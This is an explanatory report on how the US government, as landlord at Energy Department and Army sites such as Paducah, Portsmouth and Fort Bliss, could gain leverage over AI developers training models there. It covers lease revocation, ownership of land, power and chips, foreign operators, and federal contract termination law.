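# Government leverage over AI developers through hosting their training compute

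## What it means for a government to host AI training

A government hosts AI training when it owns the land, the building, the power supply or the machines that a company uses to train an AI model. Companies have mostly built their training sites on private land, but since 2025 the United States has been inviting them to build at former uranium plants and Army bases. In October 2026 the trade outlet DCD counted 35 projects under consideration on public land, 17 of them for campuses (*US considering 35 data center-related developments on public land, land records say*).

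Some of the companies that would use these sites are frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models. A frontier developer on public land depends on the state for its premises, so the state, as its landlord, can sometimes get things from it that would otherwise require a law. How much control this gives the state depends mainly on who owns which part of the site and how easily the company could move, which the announcements tend to leave out.

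### What a training run needs

During training, computers process an enormous body of text, images or other data and gradually adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, to improve its output. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sorts the technical inputs into data, algorithms and computing power, and adds that all three need skilled people. For the largest models, computing power means thousands of specialized chips working together. The chips exchange results constantly, so developers usually put them in one large data center, where they can communicate faster. A training run therefore needs chips, a building that can cool them, a very large supply of electricity, fast network links, and staff to keep it all running.

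Van Brimmer (2026), in *Savannah River draws water-thirsty AI data centers on GA-SC border*, puts the electricity demand of the data centers planned along the Savannah River at 6,325 megawatts, enough to power almost all of New York City. A single campus on federal land at Paducah, Kentucky, would draw 1,800 megawatts, more than a quarter as much.

A host government has leverage because AI training depends on physical hardware. Sastry and colleagues point out that people can easily copy and share data, algorithms and trained models, whereas chips are tangible, so outsiders can detect a large cluster and whoever controls the hardware can shut users out. Their argument concerns government control of computing power in general, and it applies only partly to a host, which controls the site but may not own the chips. A developer that has stored a copy of its model's weights elsewhere also keeps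 the model if it loses access to the site, so a host has more leverage over future training runs than over finished models.

### Why companies take public land, and why governments offer it

Developers want space and power quickly. Paducah already has transmission lines, water, fiber and open land, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026), and the energy company NextEra plans to add 2 gigawatts of gas-fired generation at or near the campus. A 2025 executive order also promised data centers faster federal permits. Waldemar Szlezak of KKR, an investment firm whose funds part-own the data center company CyrusOne, said in the U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026) that whoever can build fastest will largely decide the AI race.

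Some of the expected gain in speed is still uncertain. The power agreement at Paducah still needed approval from Kentucky's Public Service Commission when the department announced the project in July 2026. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported in April that officials at Fort Bliss, an Army base in Texas, had told the local utility they planned for 3 gigawatts of demand but had not decided where the power would come from or whether the site would join the regional grid. Federal land also brings burdens for developers. Under the Army's newest offer of sites, a developer must post security for the eventual demolition before disturbing the ground and cannot negotiate the substance of the lease, according to Holland & Knight's *Army's New SCI RFP Invites Power And Data Center Lease Proposals* (2026).

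The Department of Energy wants to use idle land at former nuclear sites to host AI data centers. At Paducah, it expects about 8,000 construction jobs, though only 600 permanent ones, and surplus electricity for the region. The Army wants computing capacity for its own AI plans, with private firms paying to build, run and eventually dismantle the data centers. Neither announcement gives influence over AI developers as a reason, but owning the property gives the government that influence whether or not the agency sought it.

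### Five powers a host may hold

A host's power over an occupant depends on the hosting terms, meaning the conditions in the lease, electricity contract or access agreement. These terms can give the host five kinds of power, but few deals will include all five.

The host's bluntest form of leverage is ending the lease. The tenant has to leave, and its chips sit idle until it finds another building with enough power. American military law favors the host by default. According to the National Law Review's *U.S. Army Seeks Power Generation and Data Center Development at Nine Bases* (2026), the statute behind these leases generally limits them to five years and lets the military revoke them, unless the secretary of the department finds that a longer or firmer lease promotes the national defense or serves the public interest.

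A host may instead step in, taking over the operation of the facility for a time without ending the contract or taking title. This is harder to do well than eviction. Taking over a training run requires engineers who understand that particular run, just as taking over a gas plant requires turbine operators, but most of those engineers work for the developer.

Priority claims let the host get computing time or electricity before other users. The Army is now writing a priority claim on electricity. It has asked companies to propose power plants, with optional data centers, at nine more bases. Holland & Knight report that, as part of the rent, any plant must be able to start supplying the base within an hour of a grid failure and continue for at least 14 days. If a data center ran on the same plant, a long grid outage could slow or stop any training there.

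A right of inspection lets the host enter, look and measure. Computing power is easy to measure, but an inspector can't tell from the electricity meter what the model is learning, only how hard the chips are working. To find out what it is learning, the inspector needs access to the developer's records or software, and an ordinary landlord has no right to either.

The last power is to set conditions on conduct, which are things the occupant must do or not do to stay. At the nine bases, the Army requires tenants to be majority American-owned and to meet its cybersecurity rules. A host could go further and require, for example, a safety test before a developer releases a model trained on the site. That would be regulation by contract, which means setting rules for companies through the terms of government deals instead of legislation. The host needs its other powers to enforce such a condition.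 Without inspection it cannot tell whether the developer ran the test properly, and without a penalty, such as losing the site, the developer has little reason to comply.

### Leverage

A host government can have formal power over a developer without being able to use it to get what it wants. In the rest of this report, leverage means the loss a host can credibly threaten to impose on a developer, weighed against the loss the host would suffer by carrying out the threat.

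In a hypothetical case, a ministry leases a site to a developer, which fills it with chips. Eviction would cost the developer $500 million in idle machines, moving costs and a late product, and the ministry $100 million in lost rent and compensation. The ministry then asks for a safety test that would cost the developer $50 million. If the developer thinks there is a one-in-five chance that refusing would lead to eviction, its expected loss from refusing is $100 million, twice the cost of the test, so it agrees.

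Suppose instead that, under the same lease, the developer has a half-empty data center in another country and can move there for $30 million. It refuses even if it is certain of eviction, because leaving is cheaper than complying. Or suppose, again under the same lease, that the developer has nowhere to go, but the ministry's own defense work runs on the same machines, so eviction would cost the ministry $2 billion. The developer would still lose $500 million if evicted, but it has good reason to think the ministry is bluffing.

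Real developers look more like the one that could move elsewhere, at least in part. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, plans to lease space on a federal site in Ohio, but Van Brimmer also reports that it plans a very large data center near Savannah, and a similarly sized one in Texas opened in 2025. The government's leverage depends on how much spare capacity those other sites would have on the day of an eviction, and a full data center would have none.

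### Landlord, customer, regulator and emergency authority

A state can deal with an AI developer in four capacities, which officials and journalists often confuse. As a landlord, it has the rights set out in the lease, which apply only to that tenant and that site. As a customer, it buys computing time or AI services, and its main leverage is that it can stop buying. As a regulator, it acts under legislation that applies to all covered companies, wherever they train. As an emergency authority, it can issue orders under special statutes without having to own anything. One such statute is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the US government put certain orders ahead of a supplier's other business.

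These capacities can belong to different governments. At Paducah the federal government is the landlord, while a state commission rules on the electricity contract. Kentucky would have to approve any electricity terms that a federal official promised the developers.

When the Army leases base land for data centers, it may or may not also be a customer. Under the leasing statute the base is the landlord, and the military buys energy under other laws, according to the National Law Review. At the nine new bases, the Army will not commit to buying any power or data center capacity, and the companies must find their own customers. For Fort Bliss and for Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, CRE Daily's *Data Center Development Accelerates on Army Bases* describes planned 50-year ground leases, under which the tenant builds on the land and the Army keeps rights to part of each facility's capacity. The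 Chinese financial press has called this trading land for computing power. Because the Army would use part of each site's capacity, closing a site would hurt the Army too, as with the ministry in the example.

Whether a government can require a developer to delay a risky model depends on the capacity in which it acts. As a landlord, it can do so only if the lease allows it. As a regulator, it needs a statute, and as an emergency authority, it needs a statute whose wording can be read to cover AI training. As a customer, it can only offer or withhold money.

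### The American sites in December 2026

The Department of Energy named 16 possible sites in April 2025 and took four of them forward: Savannah River in South Carolina, Paducah, Oak Ridge in Tennessee and the Idaho National Laboratory. Savannah River belongs to the department's nuclear weapons agency, the NNSA, which chose the contractor Amentum in July 2026 to negotiate a phased lease but warned that the choice was not a final award (NNSA, 2026). The Army had made its own conditional selections in March, Carlyle for Fort Bliss and CyrusOne for Dugway. In May, Escobar (2026), who represents El Paso in Congress, was still writing to the Army about a "proposed" lease at Fort Bliss. In August, a Utah tribe opposed the Dugway plan because it feared for its groundwater (KSL, *Goshute Indian tribe voices opposition to U.S. Army data center proposal*). The Army had not yet carried out its environmental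 review.

The clearest public commitment by a frontier developer is at Portsmouth, a former uranium enrichment plant in Ohio. OpenAI plans to lease most of the campus (Forster 2026, *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus*) for 20 years (Law360, *2 Firms Guide Ohio Uranium Site Data Center Development*). SB Energy, a Japanese-owned company, is developing the project over six years (Shillcock 2026, *OpenAI joins data center venture at former nuclear enrichment site*). The county has approved a nonbinding term sheet on taxes and payments, and a lawyer for the county told residents on November 24 that nothing was decided (Tackett 2026, *Pike County Residents Pack Waverly Meeting Over Data Center Term Sheet*).

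The federal government does not own all of the Portsmouth site, either. Ellison reports in *Tiny Piketon Nonprofit Helps Turn Portsmouth Site Toward New Industry* that the department has transferred more than 350 acres, nearly a tenth of the site, to a local nonprofit that can sell land to industry. A data center on one of those parcels would be at the Portsmouth site, but the government would have no lease to revoke.

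| Site | Planned size | Selected company | Latest status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paducah, Kentucky | 1.8 GW campus, over $100 billion | Brookfield (data center), NextEra (power) | Partnership announced July 2026; power agreement awaiting state approval; completion expected 2031 | Department of Energy |
| Portsmouth, Ohio | Up to 17 data centers, 10 GW of power plants | SB Energy, with OpenAI as main occupant | Non-binding county term sheet, November 2026; no final county agreement | Tackett, Forster |
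| Savannah River, South Carolina | 1 GW data center, about 2 GW of generation | Amentum | Lease negotiations from July 2026; still a future site in December | NNSA, Van Brimmer |
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Not established | Not established | Taken forward in 2025 to invite developers | – |
| Idaho National Laboratory | Not established | Not established | Taken forward in 2025 to invite developers | – |
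| Fort Bliss, Texas | 1,384 acres, 3 GW projected demand | Carlyle | Exclusive negotiations from March 2026; still a proposal in May | U.S. Army, Escobar |
| Dugway, Utah | 1,201 acres, 500 MW by the tribe's figure | CyrusOne | Exclusive negotiations from March 2026; still a proposal in August | U.S. Army, KSL |

The rows for Oak Ridge and Idaho may be out of date, so anyone judging a deal at either site should ask the department whether it has chosen a developer since 2025. The latest reports on the other five sites still describe plans. Fort Bliss has the nearest deadline. The Army aims to begin operations there in fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026.

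Nearly all of this leverage therefore lies in the future. A government cannot evict a developer before it moves in, or claim time on chips before they are installed. Before signing, a host can refuse the deal and write its terms. The threat of refusal is fairly weak, because the developer has sunk little money into the site and can look elsewhere. Once the chips arrive, the developer has far more to lose, but the host is then limited to the rights it wrote into the lease. The Army has already drafted those rights for the nine new bases, and bidders have until January 18, 2027 to make an offer on the lease as it stands.

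## Finding out who owns the land, building, power and chips

Before reading a lease, an assessor should list who owns and who operates each layer of the site: the land, the building, the power supply, the chips and the model weights. The assessor should also list every contract that links the state to the developer, and the companies that signed it. A government can withhold only what it owns or what a contract entitles it to, so these lists show which of the five powers are possible.

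Owner and operator need separate columns because they are often different organizations. The owner can sell the servers or lease them to someone else. The operator employs the people with the passwords, who can see which customer is running a job and stop it.

### Paducah: the developer would be a subtenant

At Paducah the Department of Energy owns the land but no part of the power supply. POWER's *Brookfield, NextEra to Develop $100B Data Center Campus at DOE's Paducah Site* reports that Brookfield, a New York investment firm, will lease land from the department and run the campus. Brookfield will also own the campus, according to CNA's *NextEra, Brookfield plan $100 billion data center at US uranium site*. NextEra will own and operate the gas plants and batteries. The electricity will reach the campus through two local cooperatives, with Big Rivers selling it wholesale and Jackson Purchase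 delivering it.

As of July 2026, Paducah had no AI developer. WTOP reported that Brookfield was still in talks with commercial partners about using the space. The partners also hadn't announced who would own the chips. Brookfield's spokesperson included the equipment, about 70% of the $100 billion, in the project's cost. That may be a sign that Brookfield or its financiers will own the chips, but a spending estimate doesn't establish ownership.

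Suppose a frontier developer now rents half the campus. The department has a lease with Brookfield, and Brookfield has a contract with the developer, but the department has no contract with the developer. If the department wants a safety test, it has to ask Brookfield to demand one, and Brookfield can do so only if its contract with the developer allows it. The department could end Brookfield's lease, but that would also evict the tenants in the other half, who have done nothing wrong. The developer might also recover part of its loss by suing Brookfield. The threat is therefore harder for the government to carry out, and puts less pressure on the developer, than if the developer were the department's direct tenant.

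An intermediary can also help the host. Brookfield would have tens of billions of dollars in western Kentucky buildings that it cannot move, whereas a developer with spare capacity elsewhere can leave. Brookfield may therefore give in to the host sooner than its tenant would, and then press the tenant to comply. How hard it can press depends on its contract with the tenant.

A government can avoid much of this by making its main tenant copy certain terms into every sublease, or by signing a separate agreement with the developer. Both are easier before the main tenant has signed up its customers. In July there was still time to do this at Paducah, because the companies had yet to negotiate and sign the final documents. The same problem could arise at Portsmouth, where SB Energy would stand between the department and OpenAI.

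### Fort Bliss: several layers undecided

According to the U.S. Army's *Enhanced use lease for commercial data centers* (2026), the solicitation that led to the Fort Bliss selection, the tenant builds, owns and runs the data center, and must restore the land before the 50-year lease ends. The Army selected Carlyle, an investment firm that does not train frontier models. The Texas Tribune reported in April that Carlyle would use most of the capacity for its own business, which presumably means renting it out. Any AI developer at Fort Bliss would then be a subtenant, as at Paducah.

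Ownership of the buildings is less certain than the solicitation suggests. The Texas Tribune reported that the local tax bill would depend partly on whether Carlyle or the Army ultimately took ownership of them. Ownership would also affect the Army's leverage. If the Army owned the buildings, it could evict an occupant and offer the next one a hall with the cooling and wiring in place, but if Carlyle owned them, the Army might get back only cleared land.

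The power plant has no settled owner either. In April, Army officials had not decided whether El Paso Electric or an independent producer would build it. ProPublica's *New Mexico and El Paso Spent Millions on Climate Plans*, published after early September, noted that the Army had shared little information about the project.

The Army's planned share of the capacity may give it a claim on chips it doesn't own, but reports differ on what the share is. The Washington Times (2026) described a dedicated portion of the computing power, while the Texas Tribune described a more secure portion of the data center. A share of computing power leaves the chips with Carlyle or one of its customers, but a secure room might hold machines that the Army bought. An assessor would need the contract to know which it is.

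Anyone checking ownership will have more than one contract to read. The solicitation included a sample Business Terms Agreement and a sample lease, and the Army reserved the right to resolve any conflict between the two at its sole discretion. For the nine newer bases, Holland & Knight describes a sequence of selection, binding term sheet and lease. A promise about subtenants or computing time could appear in the earlier document but not in the lease.

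The nine bases also differ in their power supply. Cook (2026) reports in *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects* that the Army will reject any data center proposal that doesn't include a power plant. The generators and servers would then both stand on Army land, possibly under one tenant. At Paducah, the Department of Energy may not be the landlord for the power supply, because NextEra plans to build its generation "at or near" the campus.

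### Sites where the state holds a different layer

A government can help host a developer's compute without owning the land or building. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, trains its Grok models at data centers on private land in and around Memphis, Tennessee. Its grid electricity comes from the city's utility, which buys power wholesale from the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company. xAI has also run its own gas turbines there. The federal government has no landlord's right to evict xAI or inspect the building, and its influence over the grid electricity is indirect because it supplies a city utility that has its own obligations to its customers.

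In Abu Dhabi, the state is closer to the developer. OpenAI announced in May 2025 that G42, an Emirati technology company with close ties to the ruling family, would build a 1-gigawatt cluster named Stargate UAE, which OpenAI and the American cloud company Oracle would operate. A ministry that wanted something from OpenAI could go through G42, which has its own business reasons to keep OpenAI as a customer.

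The state has the most direct leverage when it owns the machines. Venado is a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico. Investing News Network's *Historic $100B AI Hub Rises on Kentucky Nuclear Site* (2026) reports that OpenAI is deploying reasoning models on federal supercomputers, including Venado, after signing a memorandum of understanding with the Department of Energy in 2025. However, the laboratory is running finished models for research, and OpenAI trains its models elsewhere.

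| Layer | Paducah | Fort Bliss | xAI, Memphis | Stargate UAE | Venado |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land | Department of Energy | U.S. Army | Private | State-linked | US government |
| Building | Brookfield | Carlyle during the lease; final owner unsettled | Private | G42 as builder; owner not established | US government |
| Power | NextEra generates, two cooperatives deliver | Undecided | Federal wholesaler through city utility; xAI's own turbines | Not established | Not established |
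| Chips | Not announced | Not announced; Army to get a share of computing power | xAI or its financiers | Not established | US government |
| Operator | Brookfield | Carlyle | xAI | OpenAI and Oracle | Los Alamos |
| Model weights | No AI developer yet | No AI developer named | xAI | OpenAI, for its own models | OpenAI, with a working copy on the machine |
| Link between state and AI developer | Would run through Brookfield | Would run through Carlyle | Runs through the city utility | Runs at least partly through G42 | Memorandum of understanding |
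| Source | POWER, CNA, WTOP | U.S. Army, Texas Tribune | – | – | Investing News Network |

### Why the chips matter most

If a host government wants to stop a training run that is already under way, and the developer owns the chips and rents only the land, the government has to end the lease and wait out any notice period. The developer can keep training in the meantime, then move its chips to another building and continue. It loses some months, and the government has to find a new tenant.

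If a cloud company owns the chips, the developer cannot take them with it if it moves. It can ask for machines in another of the company's data centers, and a large provider may have some. The government then has to put pressure on the provider, which may serve hospitals and banks from the same building.

A host government has more leverage if it owns and operates the chips. Its staff can stop a training run the same day, without revoking a lease or moving equipment. The government also keeps a working machine that it can use itself or lend to a rival developer, so it loses much less by carrying out the threat. The developer loses the only part of the site that is scarce nearly everywhere.

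Owning a machine gives a government leverage over a developer only if the developer needs it. The US government could shut OpenAI out of Venado, the supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, but OpenAI would go on training elsewhere and the laboratory would lose a research tool. So the list of owners should also record what share of the developer's training depends on each site.

Weights need one entry for the owner and another for the location of each copy. The developer normally owns the weights, but any machine running the model has to hold a copy of them. Los Alamos therefore has OpenAI's models on government-controlled hardware, even if it has no right to copy or reuse them. At Paducah, the department would have neither the rights nor the hardware.

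### When the operator answers to another government

Outside the United States, data centers are often run by companies from another country. International law lets a state claim authority over what happens on its territory and over its own companies when they act abroad. Chile and the United States can therefore both claim authority over an American company running a data center in Chile.

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) estimated how common this is. The researchers searched 193 countries for data center projects, mostly with an AI search tool whose results they checked by hand, and found 775 existing and planned projects outside the United States, in 123 countries. They recorded each project's operator, meaning the company that ran the facility or provided cloud services from it. Few projects publish chip counts, so the researchers used reported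 investment, $360 billion in total, as a rough measure of computing capacity.

American companies operated 18% of the projects, but those projects accounted for 48% of the investment. Among projects with reported AI uses, the American share of investment was 56%. Companies from the host country accounted for 11% of all investment. Many governments had presented domestic data centers as a way to escape dependence on foreign powers, but much of the investment had not achieved this.

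Richardson and colleagues put foreign operators' share of the investment at about 53%, which looks slightly too high. It is the sum of the American 48% and the Chinese 5%, but most of the Chinese investment was inside China, where those companies are not foreign. Excluding that investment gives about 49%. The bigger uncertainty is that 36% of the investment had no identified operator, so the American share could be anywhere from 48% to 84%.

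The paper also estimates that the US government might reach 76% of the world's computing capacity, either through its territory or through American operators. A 2025 count by Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, put about 54% of capacity in the United States, and the paper adds 48% of the remaining 46%. This assumes that the sample is typical of the world outside the United States, which it may not be. The researchers warn that projects in China are underreported, which would make 76% too high. Their data also end in the third quarter of 2024, before Stargate UAE was announced.

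A legal claim is also weaker than control. Richardson and colleagues note that the result depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and agreements between the governments. In the Emirati case, the host controls the land and can send police to the site. Washington can give orders to OpenAI and Oracle, and can restrict further exports of the American-designed chips that such a campus needs. If the two governments gave opposite orders about a training run, the companies would have to disobey one of them. The operator's nationality may therefore affect a host state's control more than the terms of the ground lease do.

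The same check is useful at American sites. For example, Japan has a claim over SB Energy's parent company but a much weaker one over the Portsmouth campus.

### Mistakes that change the answer

The AI developer may not have signed the lease, and assuming that it did is the most common mistake. At both Paducah and Fort Bliss, the government chose an investment firm, and a developer that trains there may never sign anything with the government. A headline that a frontier developer is "coming to federal land" is therefore not evidence that a federal official could hold it to a promise.

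People also mistake a selection for a lease. In April the Texas Tribune described Carlyle as leasing the land at Fort Bliss, although it reported in the same article that the U.S. Army had no definitive agreement with the company. The Army has called the deal a "conditional lease award", which is easy to misread the same way. The Army has no lease to revoke until both sides sign one.

Sources can also disagree about how much land is leased. Investing News Network reported that the government would lease more than 3,500 acres at Paducah, roughly the whole site, but the Department of Energy wrote only of redeveloping portions of it. The department's announcement is the better guide, and much of the rest of the site is still undergoing nuclear cleanup. The difference matters for the same reason as the transferred parcels at Portsmouth, because the lease gives the government no hold on backup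 generators or a second data hall outside the leased parcel.

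## Reading the lease for the government's power to end it

Once an assessor knows who signed the lease, they need to find out when the government can end it. The length of the term is a poor guide, because a 50-year lease that the government can revoke at any time gives the tenant less security than a 10-year lease without that power. The law on military leases favors the government by default, while a Department of Energy lease mostly gives the government only the powers that its lawyers wrote into the lease.

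### How a federal lease ends

The simplest way for the government to end a lease is to let it expire. It needs no reason to take the land back when the term ends, and the tenant's only protection is a renewal option, if the lease has one. Mondaq's *DOE Opportunity to Lease INL Land for AI Data Centers* describes the Department of Energy's plan for the Idaho National Laboratory, under which a first lease would allow ten or more years of operation and any renewal would require a formal review. The government could use that review to ask for new conditions. But the developer knows the expiry date years ahead and can have another site ready, so expiry gives the government little leverage over training in the early years.

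A lease can also end because the tenant broke it (a "default"), for example by not paying rent or by using the land for something the lease forbids. The landlord normally has to follow several steps before evicting the tenant. EEI's *Lease of Real Property* (2011), an electricity industry draft of a military ground lease for power plants, shows the usual order. The military first tells the tenant in writing which terms the tenant is breaking. The tenant then has a fixed number of days to comply or, if that is too short, to start fixing the breach on a schedule the military approves. The military can terminate the lease only if the tenant fails to do this and the breach is material (serious). The military keeps any rent already paid.

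A right to cure, which gives the tenant a chance to correct a breach, can weaken a lease's safety conditions. Suppose a lease requires a developer to test each model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it. The developer could release a model untested, get a notice, run the test within the 60 days allowed and keep the site. By then the model may have been public for two months. For the condition to work, the lease has to say that the tenant cannot cure an untested release.

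If the statute or the lease reserves a power to revoke, the government can use it even when the tenant has not breached the lease. The two sides can also negotiate a narrower right to terminate on listed grounds, such as a national emergency. Tenants sometimes get a termination right too. EEI's draft would let the utility leave at any time on written notice, as long as it cleaned up the site.

The Department of Energy may also be able to end a lease before construction starts. Its terms for Oak Ridge allowed it to sign a conditional lease before finishing its environmental review and to end that lease if it then decided not to go ahead. Until the review was over, the tenant could design the project and apply for permits but typically could not build. Ending the lease at that stage would cost the tenant some engineering and legal fees, so threatening to do so would give the government little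 more leverage than refusing to sign.

### Military land: revocable by default

Data center deals on Army bases are enhanced use leases, which are long leases of land that the military keeps but does not currently need, in return for cash or services. Section 2667 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code authorizes them. By default, a lease can last no more than five years and "shall permit the Secretary to revoke the lease at any time", but the secretary of the military department can waive either rule by determining that this would promote the national defense or be in the public interest.

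The determinations on lease length and on revocation are separate. The planned 50-year lease at Fort Bliss needs the one on length, but making it would not remove the power to revoke. If the Secretary of the Army approved the long term and left the revocation clause in, the Army could still end Carlyle's lease the following week. An assessor should ask to see both determinations, or at least check whether the signed lease contains a revocation clause.

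The statute sets no notice period for revocation, requires no reason, and provides for no compensation. The only benefit it mentions is that the lease may give the tenant the first right to buy if the government revokes the lease in order to sell the property. A tenant whose lease is revoked therefore gets only what the lease provides.

The Army will probably give up some of this power. It wants private firms to spend billions of dollars on its land, and few banks would lend for a building that the borrower could lose at any time. The Army could drop the revocation clause or replace it with a right to revoke only in an emergency, which would presumably need the same determination. Once the secretary has signed a lease without the clause, a later secretary cannot put it back.

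Revoking the lease would also leave the Army without rent until it found a new tenant. To choose one for a site worth more than $100,000, it normally has to hold a competition, unless the secretary finds that a competition would not suit the public benefit. That would keep the Army from quickly handing the land to a more cooperative developer.

### Energy Department land: only what the lease provides

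The Department of Energy leases land under section 161g of the Atomic Energy Act, which lets it sell, lease, grant and dispose of property. Perkins Coie's *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Data Center Development on Federal Land* (2026) traces the authority for the new data center leases to this act and the Department of Energy Organization Act, and notes that the authority covers land the government acquired for atomic energy purposes. Section 161g doesn't limit leases to five years or require a revocation clause. If a lease omits a termination right, the department has to wait for a default or the end of the term.

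The department has a second leasing power, for property at sites it is closing or reconfiguring. A lease under this power can run for at most ten years, although the secretary can include an option to renew for longer if they find that this would serve national security or the public interest. The power might apply to Paducah and Portsmouth, which are former enrichment plants. The opening paragraphs of a federal lease usually cite the authority for it. OpenAI's planned 20 years at Portsmouth would be hard to fit into a ten-year lease unless the developer and its lenders were willing to rely on a renewal option.

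### The Oak Ridge terms

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025) invited companies to lease about 245 acres at Oak Ridge and attached a draft ground lease. Hellbender Press' *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* (2026) reported that the department was turning down the proposals for now and concentrating on leases at Portsmouth and Paducah. The terms of the Oak Ridge draft are still a useful sign of what the department wants from a tenant, though the leases at the other two sites may differ.

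In the main text, the department reserved a right to terminate "under certain conditions to be defined in the Lease Agreement." Sweetspot's *Request for Proposals*, a summary on a website that tracks federal contracts, lists two of those conditions from the draft lease, neither of which depends on the tenant's actions: a national emergency and a change in the mission of Oak Ridge National Laboratory.

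Both grounds could be very broad. The United States has been under at least one declared national emergency since 1979, when President Carter declared one over the Iran hostage crisis. If the clause only requires that an emergency exist, the government could have used it on any day since. A tenant would want the clause to cover only emergencies in which the government needs that particular land. The department also decides what the laboratory's mission is, so as landlord it would largely control whether that ground for eviction exists.

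The request lists another ground for termination among the clauses that the department "may" require. The department would keep reviewing the project for undue foreign influence, and it could end the lease if it found a significant risk that it could not sufficiently reduce. The tenant would have to report some events in advance, including changes to its board and new debts to lenders funded by a country of concern, a category that includes China. The tenant could not appeal the department's decision on such a review. A company that raises money often would give the department many occasions for review.

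#### Notice and lenders

Sweetspot's summary gives no notice or cure periods, so a bidder would have to look for them in the draft. For these no-fault grounds, only the notice period matters, because a tenant cannot cure a change in the laboratory's mission. A developer given 30 days' notice might have to stop a training run halfway and store its chips, but with two years it could finish the run and move the chips into a new building, which would make the threat of termination much weaker.

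The draft also covers mortgaging the lease, according to Sweetspot. A company that builds on leased land usually borrows against the lease, so the lender loses its security if the lease ends. Lenders therefore tend to ask the landlord for a copy of any default notice, extra time to cure the breach themselves, and permission to transfer the lease to a new tenant if the old one fails. These protections weaken the government's threat to end the lease over a default, because the lender will often pay the overdue rent or bring in another operator. They don't help if the government ends the lease for a national emergency, which the lender cannot cure, so the lender would want the government to pay off the loan in that case.

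At Oak Ridge, the tenant would need the department's written approval to transfer the lease or sublet, and the department could refuse for "any justifiable reason." Unless the lease approved some transfers in advance, the department could also block the replacement tenant chosen by the lender.

The request invites bidders to consider support from the department's Loan Programs Office, which guarantees private loans for energy projects. If the office guaranteed the loan for a power plant on the site and the department then ended the lease, the government might have to repay the bank, which would make eviction far more expensive. When a guaranteed project benefits from a federal lease, the tenant must also pay the rent entirely in cash at fair market value, so a host that wanted computing time as rent might have to do without the guarantee.

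#### Clearing the site

When the lease ends, the tenant must demolish any structures the government designates and restore the land to its original condition, at its own cost. The government can instead keep any improvements without paying for them. Monitoring the restored land typically takes more than five years. The clause applies to both expiry and early termination, so a tenant that lost its lease because the laboratory's mission changed would have to pay for demolition just as one that stopped paying rent would.

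This clause increases the host's leverage because the developer or its landlord loses the building and may have to pay for its removal, while the government can keep it for the next occupant. It also makes the definition of "improvements" important. Servers are normally movable equipment, but racks, cooling units and transformers fixed in place are more open to dispute, so a tenant should list in the lease what it can take away. Under the Idaho plan, the two sides would instead negotiate a period for restoration after the lease ended, which would at least give the tenant time.

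#### What happens to a subtenant

A sublease normally ends with the main lease. EEI's draft makes this explicit and adds that the landlord owes the subtenant nothing.

Developers can protect themselves with a non-disturbance agreement, a promise by the landowner to leave a subtenant in place if the main lease ends. The government has good reason to offer one, because it would gain the direct contract with the AI developer that it otherwise lacks at Paducah and Fort Bliss, and could ask for safety conditions in return. EEI's draft achieves a similar result by making every subtenant assume all the main tenant's obligations under the lease.

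### Termination for convenience belongs to purchasing

Officials who are used to buying things may assume that the government can always end a contract, and for purchases this is nearly true. Federal purchasing rules require most contracts for goods, services and construction to include a termination for convenience clause, which lets the government end the contract by paying limited costs, even if the other side has done nothing wrong. A company that has spent $30 million on a $100 million order gets back its reasonable costs and a reasonable profit on the work it has done, but no profit on the rest.

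A termination for convenience clause suits a buyer whose needs can change suddenly, as the military's do when a war ends. Courts have added the clause to contracts that left it out. In *G. L. Christian & Associates v. United States* (1963), the Army had canceled a contract for housing at Fort Polk, Louisiana, after deciding to deactivate the base. The Court of Claims read the clause into the contract because the purchasing regulations required it, so the builder could not recover the profit it had expected.

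Under a ground lease, the government supplies land instead of buying something, so those regulations don't apply and a court has no purchasing clause to read into the lease. The government must negotiate the right to end the lease or, on military land, keep the power to revoke it. If a military lease omitted the revocation clause without the secretary's determination, a court might follow *Christian* and read the clause in, because the statute requires it. A tenant relying on that omission should have the determination before it starts building.

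A lease with a termination for convenience clause also needs its own payment formula. Under a purchase contract, the government pays for work it ordered, but a data center tenant has built for itself with its own money. The formula could give the tenant nothing, the amount of its outstanding debt, the market value of the lease, or the part of the building's cost not yet written off. If a $1 billion building is written off evenly over 20 years under the lease and the government terminates after five, the tenant would get $750 million under the last formula. That would not cover chips unless the lease included them, and equipment can cost more than the building.

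A tenant may have trouble collecting a termination payment even if the lease's formula is generous. The Oak Ridge request makes any payment by the Department of Energy subject to available funds, so the tenant might have to wait for Congress to appropriate the money. On military land, section 2667 bars a lease from committing the Department of Defense to annual payments above $500,000. A single termination payment may not count as an annual payment, but a tenant counting on hundreds of millions of dollars should settle the question before signing.

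If the Army bought computing capacity at Fort Bliss through a separate purchase contract, that contract would probably contain an ordinary termination for convenience clause. The Army could then stop buying capacity while the lease continued.

### When a tenant can challenge the decision

A tenant that thinks the government acted for an improper reason can argue bad faith, but it usually loses. The decision most favorable to contractors was *Torncello v. United States* (1982). The Navy had given a company the exclusive right to certain pest control work at Navy housing in San Diego, although it already knew that it could get the work done more cheaply elsewhere. It then sent the work elsewhere and defended this as a termination for convenience. The Court of Claims rejected that defense because nothing had changed since the Navy signed, and a promise that the Navy could ignore without liability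 would not have bound it to anything.

The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for these cases, read *Torncello* narrowly in *Krygoski Construction Co. v. United States* (1996). The Army Corps of Engineers had hired a company to demolish an old air base in Michigan, found far more asbestos than it had expected, and terminated the contract so that it could invite new bids. The court upheld the termination. It limited *Torncello* to cases in which the government never intended to keep its promise. In other cases, it asked whether the officials had acted in bad faith or abused their discretion. Courts presume that officials act in good faith, and a contractor needs clear and convincing evidence to show otherwise.

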